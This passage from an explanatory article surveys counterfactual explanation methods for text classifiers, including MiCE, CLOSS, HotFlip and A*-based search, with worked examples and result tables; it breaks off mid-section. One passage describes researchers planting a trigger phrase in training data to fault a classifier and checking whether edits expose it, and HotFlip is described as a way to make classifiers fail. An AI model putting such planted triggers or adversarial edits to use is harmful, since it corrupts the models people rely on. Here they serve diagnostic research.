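# Counterfactual explanations for text classifiers and large language models

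## What a counterfactual explanation of a text prediction is

A counterfactual explanation of a text prediction is a small edit to a text that makes a model give a different answer. The model may be a text classifier, which assigns each text a label from a fixed set, such as "positive" and "negative", or a large language model that answers questions about a text. These models compute their answers from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly from them, but checking whether an edit changes the answer requires only the model's inputs and outputs. Developers use these edits to debug classifiers and look for biases in them.

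A classifier that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative" might give the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" a 0.91 probability of being positive. Changing "superb" to "wooden" lowers that probability to 0.07, so the classifier answers "negative". (The figures in this example are invented.) The edited review is the counterfactual, the classifier is the explained model, and "negative", the answer the edit is meant to produce, is the target label. The explanation is that if the review had called the acting wooden, the classifier would have answered "negative".

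### The formal problem

The standard definition comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an article about automated decisions about people. In its example, a system refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that it would have granted the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without having to understand the system. Many such statements can be true of a single refusal, so Wachter and colleagues considered the ideal one to be the one that changes the facts as little as possible, an idea related to the "closest possible world" of analytic philosophy.

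For text, write x for the original, f for the explained model, y′ for the target label and d for some measure of the distance between two texts. The counterfactual x′ is then

$$x' = \arg\min_{z}\; d(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) = y'$$

The counterfactual is the text z nearest to x among all the texts to which the model gives the target label. If d counts changed words, the "wooden" edit has a distance of 1, and no counterfactual can be nearer, because the only text at distance 0 is the review itself. There may be ties, since "dreadful" might work just as well. Geometrically, the counterfactual is the nearest text on the other side of the model's decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one answer from inputs that get another.

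Wachter and colleagues solved a softened version of this problem, in which f returns a numerical score and y′ is a target score:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises a score that misses the target, the second penalises distance from the original, and λ sets the weight of the first relative to the second. The procedure solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. Finding each solution relies on the gradient, a list of how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly.

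Later definitions differ in how strict they are, which can affect results. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, fix a target label, as above. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, require only that the answer change, f(x′) ≠ f(x). With two labels, these conditions are equivalent. With four, an edit meant to turn a business story into a sports story may turn it into world news instead, which satisfies only the second definition. Gilo and Markovitch (2022), in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, also require the probability of the target label to exceed a chosen threshold and the edited text to stay within its domain, so that an edited film review is still a film review.

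### Why text makes it hard

Wachter and colleagues' search for counterfactuals produced invalid values when a variable could not change in small steps the way income can. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance-exam score and race, which the dataset codes as 0 or 1. The search returned students whose race was 0.3 or 0.9, and some whose race was below zero. They fixed this by running the search twice, with race held at 0 and then at 1, and keeping the result closer to the original student.

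Every position in a text is a variable of that sort, with tens of thousands of possible values. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 240,000 ways to replace one word of the eight-word review and about 25 billion ways to replace two. For a 230-word review, there are about 24 trillion ways to replace two words, not counting edits that add or delete words, so running the model on every candidate is infeasible.

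Gradients do not easily solve this problem. A language model or neural classifier reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works on. Pope and Fern (2021) explain in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* that an optimiser can adjust the embeddings smoothly towards the target label, even though it cannot adjust the words. But the resulting embeddings may not match any token, so Pope and Fern use a language model to turn them back into words.

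Most of the candidates are also not English. "The plot drags, but the acting is refund" is one word away from the original, and the classifier will label it, as it labels any string. That label is poor evidence of how the classifier handles real reviews. Wachter and colleagues noticed the same problem in image recognition, where barely visible changes to a picture can change a classifier's output, apparently because the altered picture lies slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that a counterfactual must come from a *possible* world, and that this matters at least as much as closeness.

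Practical methods therefore settle for a good edit without proving that it is the nearest one. Kalyvas and colleagues say that they measure how close their counterfactuals are to the originals but do not claim that no closer ones exist. To keep the text natural, many methods use a language model as the generator, the system that writes the counterfactual. Some use a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words from the words around them. If the last word of the review is hidden, the model might propose "great", "good" or "terrible". Others use an instruction-following language model, which writes text in reply to a request in ordinary language. The request can simply include a film review and ask the model to flip its sentiment in as few edits as possible.

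### "Why p and not q?"

Part of the case for explaining predictions this way is that when people explain an event to one another, the explanation depends on what they compare the event with. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year and not in other years, but it does not explain why India had a famine when other countries with a drought had none. The failure to build up food reserves might explain that.

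Explanations of this kind are called contrastive. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, Miller (2017) argues that everyday explanations generally take this form. People ask why p happened rather than q, often without naming q. Such questions are also easier to answer. To explain why a program labelled an insect a beetle and not a spider, one need only point out that the insect has six legs, whereas a full account of the label would also have to mention its eyes, wings and lack of a stinger.

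Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, applied the idea to text. Their example is the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", whose answer is "the drawer". The answer is not "on the bed" because pillow cases on a bed are in use. The matching edit deletes "not" from the question, which makes "on the bed" the right answer. That explanation doesn't rule out "in the laundry hamper", since a pillow case in a hamper is not in use either. The hamper is wrong because its contents are dirty, and the matching edit changes "clean" to "dirty". The word to edit therefore depends on the choice of q.

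Some authors use "counterfactual" for q itself, but Miller uses "foil" for the outcome that did not happen and "counterfactual" for the changed circumstance. In the film review, "negative" is the foil and the sentence about wooden acting is the counterfactual. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes, are often conflated with counterfactual explanations, which explore changes to the input. An edit aimed at a chosen target label is both kinds of explanation, since the label supplies q and the edit supplies the difference.

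The psychology gives a reason to expect that people will find an edit easy to follow, but it isn't evidence that the edit changes what the model relied on. Somebody also has to choose the alternative label, q. A two-label classifier has only one possible q, but with more labels the method needs a rule. In their experiments, Ross and colleagues used the label the model ranked second, though a user who asks "why Business?" may have had the third-ranked label in mind.

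### Edits and highlights

The usual alternative to an edit is a highlight, which marks the words that mattered most. Highlights are based on an attribution, a score for each word that estimates how much it contributed to the prediction. One common method computes this score from the gradient. For the film review, an attribution method might give "superb" +0.6 and "drags" −0.3. These scores show that "superb" pushed the classifier towards "positive", but they don't show which replacement would change the prediction, for example whether "decent" would be enough or it would take "wooden".

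Ross and colleagues object that highlights do not specify q. Most don't, but some can. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for making contrastive highlights. The method keeps only the part of the model's internal representation that separates two chosen labels, then measures how far hiding a word shifts the balance between them. The paper illustrates the aim with a dentist's biography, where a link to a medical centre helps answer "why a dentist rather than an accountant?" but hardly helps answer "why a dentist rather than a surgeon?". Edits and highlights can therefore both be contrastive, but an edit also supplies replacement wording, so anyone with access to the model can run it on the new text and check whether the answer changes.

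Attribution scores every word, while a single counterfactual shows only one way to change the prediction. The "wooden" edit leaves "drags" alone, but "drags" may still have influenced the prediction. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They suggest offering several different counterfactuals for the same decision. Attribution and counterfactuals can also be combined. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025), a language model names the three most important words in a film review, rewrites the review to flip its label, and then reconsiders its three words in light of the rewrite.

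### What makes a counterfactual a good one

A counterfactual is valid if the explained model gives it the target label. Minimality, sometimes called "proximity" or "sparsity", is how little of the original text the edit changes. Fluency, also called "plausibility", is how natural the edited text sounds. The true label is separate from these three properties and is the answer a competent human reader would give, regardless of the model's prediction. The table shows all four for the film review, again with invented probabilities.

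| Text | Probability of "positive" | Valid? | Words changed | Fluent? | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plot drags, but the acting is superb. | 0.91 | (original) | – | yes | positive |
| The plot drags, but the acting is wooden. | 0.07 | yes | 1 | yes | negative |
| The plot drags, but the acting is decent. | 0.68 | no | 1 | yes | arguable |
| The plot drags, but the acting is refund. | 0.31 | yes | 1 | no | none |
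| A dreary mess that I switched off after an hour. | 0.02 | yes | all | yes | negative |
| The plot drags, but the acting is faultless. | 0.38 | yes | 1 | yes | positive |

The "dreary mess" example shows that validity is worth little by itself. Anyone can get a negative label by replacing the review with a hostile one, but the result explains nothing about the original. The "faultless" edit is valid, small and fluent, but a human reader would still call the review positive, so the classifier is now wrong, perhaps because it reacts to the "fault" in "faultless". Researchers who attack classifiers look for such cases and call them adversarial examples. Pope and Fern point out that the definition of a counterfactual does not require a human reader's label to stay the same.

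### The recurring datasets

Experiments in this field reuse the same few public collections of labelled text. Two of them, IMDb and SST-2, consist of film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". IMDb has full-length reviews, which average about 230 tokens in Ross and colleagues' experiments. SST-2 has some 70,000 short sentences, according to McAleese and Keane, and the review of the dragging plot resembles them. Longer texts are harder to work with and require more computation because they have more places to edit. Pope and Fern kept only IMDb reviews of at most 100 words.

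*Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) built AG News, a dataset for classifying news by topic, from the four largest categories of a bigger archive: World, Sports, Business, and Sci/Tech. Each item has a headline and a short description, and there are 120,000 items for training and 7,600 for testing. The dataset is still used, for instance in *ISBC* (2026), a study of text embeddings. Because there are four labels, a counterfactual for any article can target one of three other labels.

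SNLI is a dataset for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced it with 570,152 sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. The true label can be uncertain. For one hypothesis, about a happy woman in a fairy costume, three annotators chose "neutral", one "entailment" and one "contradiction".

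Counterfactual edits to SNLI pairs tend to change the content more than edits to film reviews do. An example in *iFlip* (2026) has the premise "Man in robe making designs on dirt ground" and the hypothesis "A man making designs in the dirt outside". The explained model labels the pair "neutral", and the target label is "contradiction". Changing "outside" to "outdoors" doesn't change the model's label. Changing the hypothesis so that the man is "carefully cleaning a spotless carpet indoors" does produce the target label, but it keeps little of the original wording. Kalyvas and colleagues saw a similar difference when ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families wrote counterfactuals. Swapping a few sentiment words was often enough for film reviews, whereas changing the relation between two sentences often meant changing who was in the scene or what they were doing.

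## Searching over word deletions and substitutions

The simplest way to edit a text is to delete words from it. The film review about the dragging plot has seven distinct words ("the" occurs twice), which gives only 127 sets of words to delete, compared with about 25 billion ways to replace two words. But the number of sets doubles with each additional distinct word. A document with 100 distinct words has about 10³⁰ sets, so even a method that only deletes words has to search selectively.

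### Deleting words until the label changes

In 2014, Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, presented such a method for document classifiers in general. Their main test case was the task of keeping online advertisements off objectionable web pages, where a company's staff may have to explain why the classifier flagged a particular page. Martens and Provost define an explanation as a set of words E in a document D that meets two conditions. Removing all of E changes the class, and removing only part of E does not:

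$$C(D \setminus E) \neq C(D), \qquad C(D \setminus E') = C(D) \ \text{ for every } E' \subsetneq E$$

A set of words can meet both conditions without being the smallest set that does. For example, one web page in their data had an explanation of four words and others of six.

The search works as follows:

1. Remove each word in turn and run the classifier on the rest. Any word whose removal changes the class is an explanation by itself.
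2. Among the sets that did not change the class, take the one that moved the score furthest towards a change, and form every set that adds one more word to it.
3. Discard any new set that contains an explanation already found, and test the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for up to 30 rounds.

For the film review, with invented probabilities, the most informative tests might be these:

| Round | Words removed | Text left | Probability of "positive" |
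|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | The plot drags, but the acting is. | 0.55 |
| 1 | but | The plot drags, the acting is superb. | 0.84 |
| 1 | drags | The plot, but the acting is superb. | 0.96 |
| 2 | superb, acting | The plot drags, but the is. | 0.52 |
| 2 | superb, but | The plot drags, the acting is. | 0.46 |

No single deletion changes the label. Deleting "superb" comes closest, so the second round pairs "superb" with each of the other six words, and deleting "superb" and "but" together brings the probability below 0.5. The search runs the classifier on 13 edited texts, whereas testing each word alone and every pair would take 28 runs. Gilo and Markovitch point out that the result differs from what most researchers mean by a counterfactual, because it is a set of words, not a complete text with the other label.

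For a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word and compares the total with a threshold, the first explanation found is always one of the smallest possible. Suppose a page scores 1.0 above the threshold and its strongest words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Removing the top two lowers the score by only 0.9, and no other pair lowers it more. At least three words must therefore be removed, and the search removes the top three, which lowers the score by 1.1. The proof does not apply to nonlinear models, in which a word's effect depends on the other words present.

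Martens and Provost tested the method on 25,706 web pages with two support vector machines, a type of classifier common at the time. With explanations limited to 30 words, they could explain 84% of the linear model's "adult" classifications and 82% of the nonlinear model's. The smallest explanations averaged 15 words for the linear model and 11 for the nonlinear one. Finding the first explanation took about three seconds for the linear model and nearly three minutes for the nonlinear one, mainly because the nonlinear model ran more slowly.

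Some explanations contained surprising words such as "welcome" and "enter", which are typical of the entrance pages of adult sites. Others exposed labelling errors, because the listed words left little doubt that the classifier was right to call several pages adult when people had labelled them harmless. A general list of the model's most heavily weighted words was much less useful, since it took more than 2,000 of them to cover the explanations for half the pages.

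Deletion works best when one label is the default, which a classifier gives when it finds no evidence for any other. For example, deleting the evidence for "adult" changes the label to "not adult". Deletion works less well for changing the default label to another, because it cannot add evidence that the text lacks. The one-word review "Superb" contains nothing negative to uncover, so a method has to replace the word to make the review negative.

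### Estimating the effect of a swap

Testing every one-word replacement in the film review would take about 240,000 runs of the classifier. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, avoid this by estimating the effects of all the replacements from a single gradient. Let s(x) be the probability of the target label, e_a the embedding of the current token at position i, and e_b the embedding of a possible replacement. The estimated effect of the swap is

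$$s(x_{i:a\to b}) - s(x) \;\approx\; (e_b - e_a)\cdot \nabla_{e_i}\, s(x)$$

The gradient on the right holds one rate of change for each number in the embedding at position i. Multiplying these rates by the differences between the two embeddings, and adding up the results, predicts the total change. One forward pass through the model and one backward pass supply the gradients for every position, after which each swap costs only a few multiplications. (HotFlip's own formula uses the loss, a measure of the model's error, because its purpose is to make classifiers fail. For a counterfactual, the target label's probability takes its place.)

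The formula is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the probability keeps changing at the rate measured at the original word. That is accurate for tiny steps, but no other word is a tiny step away from "superb". Suppose, with invented two-number embeddings, that "superb" is (2, 1), "wooden" is (−1, 1) and "refund" is (−3, 2), and that the gradient for "negative" is (−0.2, 0.1). The estimated rise is 0.6 for "wooden" and 1.1 for "refund". The second figure is impossible, since the probability of "negative" starts at 0.09 and cannot exceed 1. The ranking is also wrong, because in the earlier example "wooden" raised the probability by 0.84 and "refund" by only 0.60.

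Adding up separate estimates for several swaps introduces a further error, because one edit can change the effect of the next. In a question-answering model studied in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018), deleting one unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word in a question to the least important. HotFlip therefore recalculates the gradient after each swap and uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial edits at each step and extends only those.

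The approximation can work well. Feng and colleagues used it to choose which words to delete and report that it picked the same words as testing every deletion. It is sensible to use the gradient to shortlist edited texts and then run the classifier on those. Gradients can also help choose which words to hide from a masked language model, as in the MiCE method of Ross and colleagues.

At the word level, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps likely to preserve the meaning, such as "good" for "terrific". In SST, the collection behind SST-2, they could fool a sentiment classifier this way on just 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. A search for counterfactuals has many more edits to choose from because it may also make changes they ruled out, such as "good" to "bad".

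### CLOSS: choosing swaps that work together

Pope and Fern designed their method, CLOSS, to find replacements that are both plausible in context and effective in combination. It has three steps.

CLOSS first produces candidate words for each position in the text. It moves the text's embeddings towards the target label in 30 small steps, with a penalty on the total change so that most positions stay nearly where they were. After each step, a language model built on the classifier's internal layers supplies one new word per position, giving 30 candidates for each.

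The second step scores the candidates with Shapley values from game theory. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds to the teams it could join. Here the players are word swaps, and a team's worth is how far its swaps together move the classifier towards the target label. Suppose that changing "superb" to "decent" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.23, changing "but" to "and" lowers it by 0.03, and making both changes lowers it by 0.51. The swap to "and" adds 0.03 if it comes first and 0.28 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.155. The value for "decent" is the average of 0.23 and 0.48, or 0.355. The swap to "and" has little effect alone, but the two swaps together lower the probability from 0.91 to 0.40 and change the label.

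With hundreds of candidates, nobody can test every team. CLOSS uses the gradient to select the most influential positions, then tests random teams of a fixed size and estimates the value of each swap s as

$$SV(s) = \text{mean worth of teams with } s \;-\; \text{mean worth of teams without } s$$

Every test counts towards the estimates for all the swaps in the group. At the default settings, about 300 tests are enough, however long the text is.

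In the third step, a beam search assembles the counterfactual. It keeps 15 partial edits at a time and extends each with the swaps that have the highest Shapley values. It ranks the results by the target label's probability minus the fraction of words changed, and stops as soon as one changes the label.

Pope and Fern tested CLOSS on classifiers built from RoBERTa and BERT, two language models from 2018–19. On short IMDb reviews, CLOSS failed to change the label for about 4% of inputs with either model, and its successful edits changed about 3% of the tokens, or roughly two words per review. When they ranked swaps by the gradient instead of by Shapley values, the failure rate rose to 9.4% for RoBERTa and 11.6% for BERT, and the edits changed more than 5% of the tokens. Even with a wider beam search, ranking by the gradient performed worse than ranking by Shapley values.

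Some of the edits give clues about how the classifiers make predictions. In a review of a *Columbo* episode, changing "best" to "worst" made BERT answer "negative", though every other sentence was still favourable. Pope and Fern take this as a sign that a few sentiment words may trigger the prediction while the model ignores most of the text. When a classifier had to judge whether a passage answers a question, replacing "commentators" in the question with "agreements" changed its output to "yes", apparently because the passage contained the word "agreement". The edited question makes no sense, but the change suggests that the classifier relies on words that appear in both the question and the passage.

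CLOSS needs access to the model's internals, and it can replace words but not insert or delete them.

### Searching outwards from the original text

Gilo and Markovitch need only the classifier's output probabilities, so their method also works for models that have no gradients, such as random forests. It begins by finding the training text nearest to the original among those the classifier gives the target label. That text is already a valid counterfactual, though usually a distant one, and it serves as the answer to beat. The search for something closer starts from the original. (The account in Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, has the search start from the training text and shrink the edit from there, which is not how the published algorithm works.)

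At each step, the search can delete, insert, or replace a word. Some replacements come from a masked language model further trained on texts of the target class. Others come from lists of words that are unusually common in that class, matched by part of speech so that an adjective replaces an adjective. A second language model scores each candidate, and the search rejects any that is much less likely than the original.

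The search is a variant of weighted A\*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths, and it always continues from the text with the lowest value of

$$f = (1-w)\,g + w\,h$$

Here g is the distance from the original, and h is the shortfall in the target label's probability, as a fraction of the required threshold. The first search uses w = 1, so it follows whichever route to a label change appears quickest. Each later search halves w, which gives more weight to staying close to the original.

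Two edits of the film review have not yet changed its label, with a threshold of 0.5. Changing "superb" to "decent" gives a 0.32 probability of "negative", so g = 0.125 (one word in eight) and h = 0.36. A two-word edit gives a probability of 0.47, so g = 0.25 and h = 0.06. At w = 1 and w = 0.5, the search continues from the two-word edit. At w = 0.25, f is 0.184 for "decent" and 0.203 for the two-word edit, so the search continues from "decent". The user can stop the search at any time and take the closest counterfactual found so far.

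When the explained model was a random forest, the average distance was 0.09 of the original's length on SST sentences but 0.43 on Yelp business reviews, which are longer. The high Yelp average probably means that for many reviews the search found nothing closer than the training text. Three raters judged on a five-point scale whether 50 of the edited SST texts were film reviews. The edited texts averaged 3.33 and the originals 3.66, but the difference was not statistically significant in this small sample.

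### When the edited text is broken

Deleting words can leave text that no one would write in a review, such as "The plot drags, the acting is". This hardly matters for the classifiers of Martens and Provost, which use only word counts, not word order. Neural classifiers do use word order, and their training texts are mostly complete sentences. If a neural classifier changes its answer after a deletion, the cause may be the missing word or the unnatural text that remains. Substitutions carry the same risk, and *Noiser* (2025) warns that even minor ones can take a text outside the range of the training data.

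When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto's 100th birthday, a classifier that reads text letter by letter changed its label from "World" (57%) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). CLOSS changed "this underrated movie" to "thisecrated movie", and BERT then labelled the review negative, even though the review still began and ended with "fantastic!". Pope and Fern suggest that CLOSS may produce such non-words because it cannot delete text.

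Broken text can also hide the importance of a word. Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same. A question-answering model gave the same correct answer when "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On SNLI pairs labelled "entailment", people's accuracy fell from 76% to 28% when they saw the shortened versions. These models predate BERT, but the finding shows why an unchanged answer after a deletion is weak evidence that the deleted word was unimportant.

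Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make the objection more precise. They accept that, for a single trained model, the change to the input caused the change in the output. But people expect the explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and it may not. For example, suppose a BERT classifier is trained only on single words from a sentiment dictionary, and an explanation replaces the word with a blank marker. The training data never included the marker, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random numbers with which training began. A second model trained on the same data might give a different output.

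Their remedy is to also train the classifier on texts with most of the words removed, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. Developers can do this while they are still training a classifier, but it does not help explain one already in use, because retraining produces a different model.

### Probing with fluent rewrites

The alternative is to keep the model and repair the text. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does this for LIME, a widely used attribution method. LIME repeatedly deletes random words from a text, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear model that gives every word a weight. Many of the resulting texts are fragments such as "movie bad". LIME-LLM also selects words to remove, but it has a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fill the gaps without changing the other words. Claude writes 20 versions of each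 text, half meant to keep the label and half meant to push the classifier towards another one.

The result is a score for each word rather than a counterfactual, so Mihaila and colleagues compared the scores with words that human annotators had marked as important and did not measure label changes. They used 150 texts and BERT classifiers. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would get about 0.5.

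| Task | LIME | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 0.510 | 0.681 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 0.336 | 0.627 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.255 | 0.598 |

The gains are large, but they are weak evidence that fluent probes reveal more about the classifier. On SST-2, a gradient-based method that needs no rewritten texts reached 0.665, almost the same as LIME-LLM. On CoLA, LIME scored 0.255, which means it consistently ranked the marked words low. The paper attributes this to broken texts that carry no signal, but a lack of signal would give a score near 0.5, so the result needs another explanation.

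Agreement with human annotators does not show that an explanation is accurate, because an accurate explanation should disagree with them when the classifier relies on an irrelevant word. LIME-LLM deliberately favours masking words that look important, such as strong sentiment words, and its developers refined the prompts on examples with marked words. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the language model's knowledge of what people find important. Filling the gap left by a masked word also changes what the test measures. When "wooden" replaces "superb", the text loses a positive word and gains a negative one, so the change in the classifier's output does not show how much each contributed.

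## Masking the important words and refilling them

A language model that fills gaps fluently can also write counterfactuals. The method masks the words that mattered most to the prediction, and the model fills the gaps with words that suit the target label. Wang and colleagues list more than a dozen systems that generate counterfactuals by refilling masked text. One of them, MiCE, by Ross and colleagues, became a common baseline for later work.

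MiCE uses two models. The model being explained stays fixed. The generator, which Ross and colleagues call the editor, is T5, a language model originally trained to restore missing stretches of text.

### Teaching the editor what a label means

Without further training, T5 fills a gap with whatever fits the surrounding words. In "The plot drags, but the acting is ___", the "but" calls for praise, so most of its suggestions would probably leave the review positive. The first stage of MiCE trains T5 to take a label into account:

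1. Take a text from the classifier's training data, with either the annotators' label or the classifier's own prediction.
2. Score each token by how strongly it affects the classifier's output for that label.
3. Hide the highest-scoring tokens, between 20% and 55% of the text, and merge neighbouring hidden tokens into one gap.
4. Put the label in front of the text and train T5 to restore the hidden words.

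The importance score of token i comes from the gradient:

$$g_i = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial s_y(x)}{\partial e_{i,k}}\right|$$

Here s_y is the classifier's raw score for label y, and e_{i,k} is the k-th number in the token's embedding. The formula adds up the absolute values of the rates of change, so it measures how sensitive the classifier is to a token. It doesn't identify which replacement would change the label, and MiCE leaves that choice to the editor.

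For the film review, the editor might receive "positive" followed by "The plot drags, but the acting is ___" and learn to fill the gap with "superb". The important words are good ones to hide because the label helps the editor predict them. If the gap were at "plot", the label would be little help.

### Finding how much to hide

In the second stage, MiCE puts the target label in front of the text instead. Given "negative" and the same gap, the editor is now more likely to fill it with "wooden". MiCE again uses gradients to choose which words to hide, but it must also choose how many, because hiding too few may leave the label unchanged and hiding too many rewrites the review.

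MiCE uses a binary search between 0% and 55% to choose what share of the text to mask. It starts at 27.5%, and the editor generates 15 versions of the text. The next step masks 13.75% if any version gets the target label, and 41.25% if none does. Four steps narrow the share to a range of about 3.4 percentage points, or about eight tokens in a 230-token review.

If no version has the target label, MiCE keeps the three that came closest and edits each of them again, for at most three rounds. The first round starts from one text and produces 4 × 15 = 60 candidates. Each later round starts from three texts and produces 3 × 4 × 15 = 180, so the maximum is 420. The search is slow because the editor has to write every candidate and the classifier has to label it. An IMDb review took about 15 seconds on average, so Ross and colleagues tested only 5,000 of the 25,000 reviews in the test set, which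 takes about 21 hours at that rate.

### Results on three tasks

Ross and colleagues explained three classifiers built on the large version of RoBERTa. Besides IMDb, they used Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts that they sorted into six topics, and RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about reading passages. The fluency column compares a language model's error on the edited text with its error on the original, so a value of 1 means that the two are equally fluent by this measure.

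| Dataset | Classifier's accuracy | Flip rate | Words changed | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 95.9% | 1.000 | 17.3% | 0.981 |
| Newsgroups | 85.3% | 0.992 | 26.1% | 0.968 |
| RACE | 84% | 0.915 | 33.1% | 0.981 |

These figures are for an editor trained on the classifier's own predictions. Training it on the annotators' labels raised the flip rate on RACE to 0.945 and made little difference elsewhere, so MiCE can work with unlabeled texts.

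The edits are valid, but many are large. They changed about 40 words of an average IMDb review and a third of the passage on RACE. An edit can also have a fluency score near 1 and still not make sense. For example, MiCE repeatedly replaced "Giants" with "Atheists" in a post about New York's sports stadiums to move it from the "rec" topic to "alt", which includes a group on atheism. In the edited post, the Atheists negotiate with the Mets over a stadium.

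### Which part does the work

Ross and colleagues also ran MiCE on IMDb with parts of it removed or replaced.

| Version of MiCE | Flip rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.000 | 17.3% |
| Random words hidden while training the editor | 1.000 | 25.7% |
| Label given in training but not when editing | 0.999 | 32.7% |
| Editor not trained on the task | 0.995 | 36.0% |
| Label given when editing but not in training | 0.997 | 36.2% |
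| Label given at neither stage | 0.994 | 36.9% |

Training the editor and giving it the label roughly halve the size of the edit but barely change the flip rate. Even an editor that is never given a label changes the prediction for 99.4% of reviews, because the search tries hundreds of edits and keeps the ones that flip the classifier's output. The label has to be provided during both training and editing, since an editor that hasn't learned what a label such as "negative" means gains almost nothing from being given one.

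On harder tasks, the choice of words to mask also affects the flip rate. Random masking lowered it from 0.915 to 0.799 on RACE and from 0.992 to 0.968 on Newsgroups.

### Debugging with the edits

One edit to an IMDb review changed the rating at the end from 7/10 to 4/10. The classifier then predicted "negative", although the review still praised the acting, the characters and the story. Ross and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied on ratings, so they looked for tokens that MiCE removed or inserted unusually often in the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of the words. When the target was "negative", the five most over-represented removals were "10/10", "8/10", "7/10", "9" and "enjoyable". When the target was "positive", the most over-represented removal was "4/10".

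The single edit is good evidence that the rating could determine that prediction. The list is less direct evidence about the classifier, because the editor was trained on the same reviews and would have learned that low ratings go with "negative". The removed words are better evidence about the classifier than the inserted ones, because the classifier's gradients determine which words to hide.

Edits can also help explain a wrong answer. In one RACE passage, Mark takes his first flight in George's small plane and thanks him for "those two trips", meaning his first and his last. The classifier answered "twice" when asked how often Mark went up. MiCE's edit towards the correct answer, "only once", replaced "two trips" with "tricks". This suggests that the classifier took the joke literally, which a developer could test on other passages with non-literal language.

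In a further experiment, Ross and colleagues planted a fault in a classifier by putting the phrase "It is interesting to note that" in front of the sentence containing the right answer in 10% of RACE training examples. This classifier and the normal one were both 84% accurate, so accuracy alone could not expose the fault. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits contained "interesting to note that". A highlight could not have revealed the fault in a passage that lacked the phrase, because it can only mark words already there. However, the appendix gives no matching figure for the normal classifier, and an editor trained on the altered passages might insert the phrase merely because it appeared in its training data.

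MiCE's edits also differ from the ones people make. On 76 IMDb reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the sentiment, the human edits changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE's changed 17.9%, but on average MiCE edited only 30% of the words the people had changed. The low overlap is not necessarily a fault, because the people were trying to change the true label, while MiCE is designed to change the classifier's prediction.

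### Signs that a smaller edit existed

MiCE does not check whether part of an edit would have been enough to change the prediction. Martens and Provost's definition of an explanation rules out superfluous deletions, but Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their search takes too much computation for them to offer a similar guarantee.

Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, found a way to detect some of the misses. They give the counterfactual back to the same method and ask for an edit in the opposite direction. Undoing the first edit would restore the original text and its label, so the second edit never needs to be larger than the first. If E(x) is the edited version of x and d is the number of words changed, the excess is

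$$\text{inc}(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; d(E(E(x)), E(x)) - d(E(x), x)\bigr)$$

If the first edit changes five words and the return edit changes nine, the return edit is at least four words larger than necessary, because undoing the first edit would change only five. In one example, MiCE changes "This movie was fantastic!" to "This movie was awful!", but its return edit introduces a stray space, which restoring "fantastic" would have avoided. Two edits of the same size are not necessarily minimal, since both may be too large.

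### Filling the surest gap first

T5 fills gaps from left to right. Betti, Abrate and colleagues (2023), in *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals*, question that order. Their method, RELITC, keeps MiCE's overall plan but uses BERT as the editor and starts with the gap it is most certain about. For each gap, BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability p, and the entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

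$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\,\log p(w)$$

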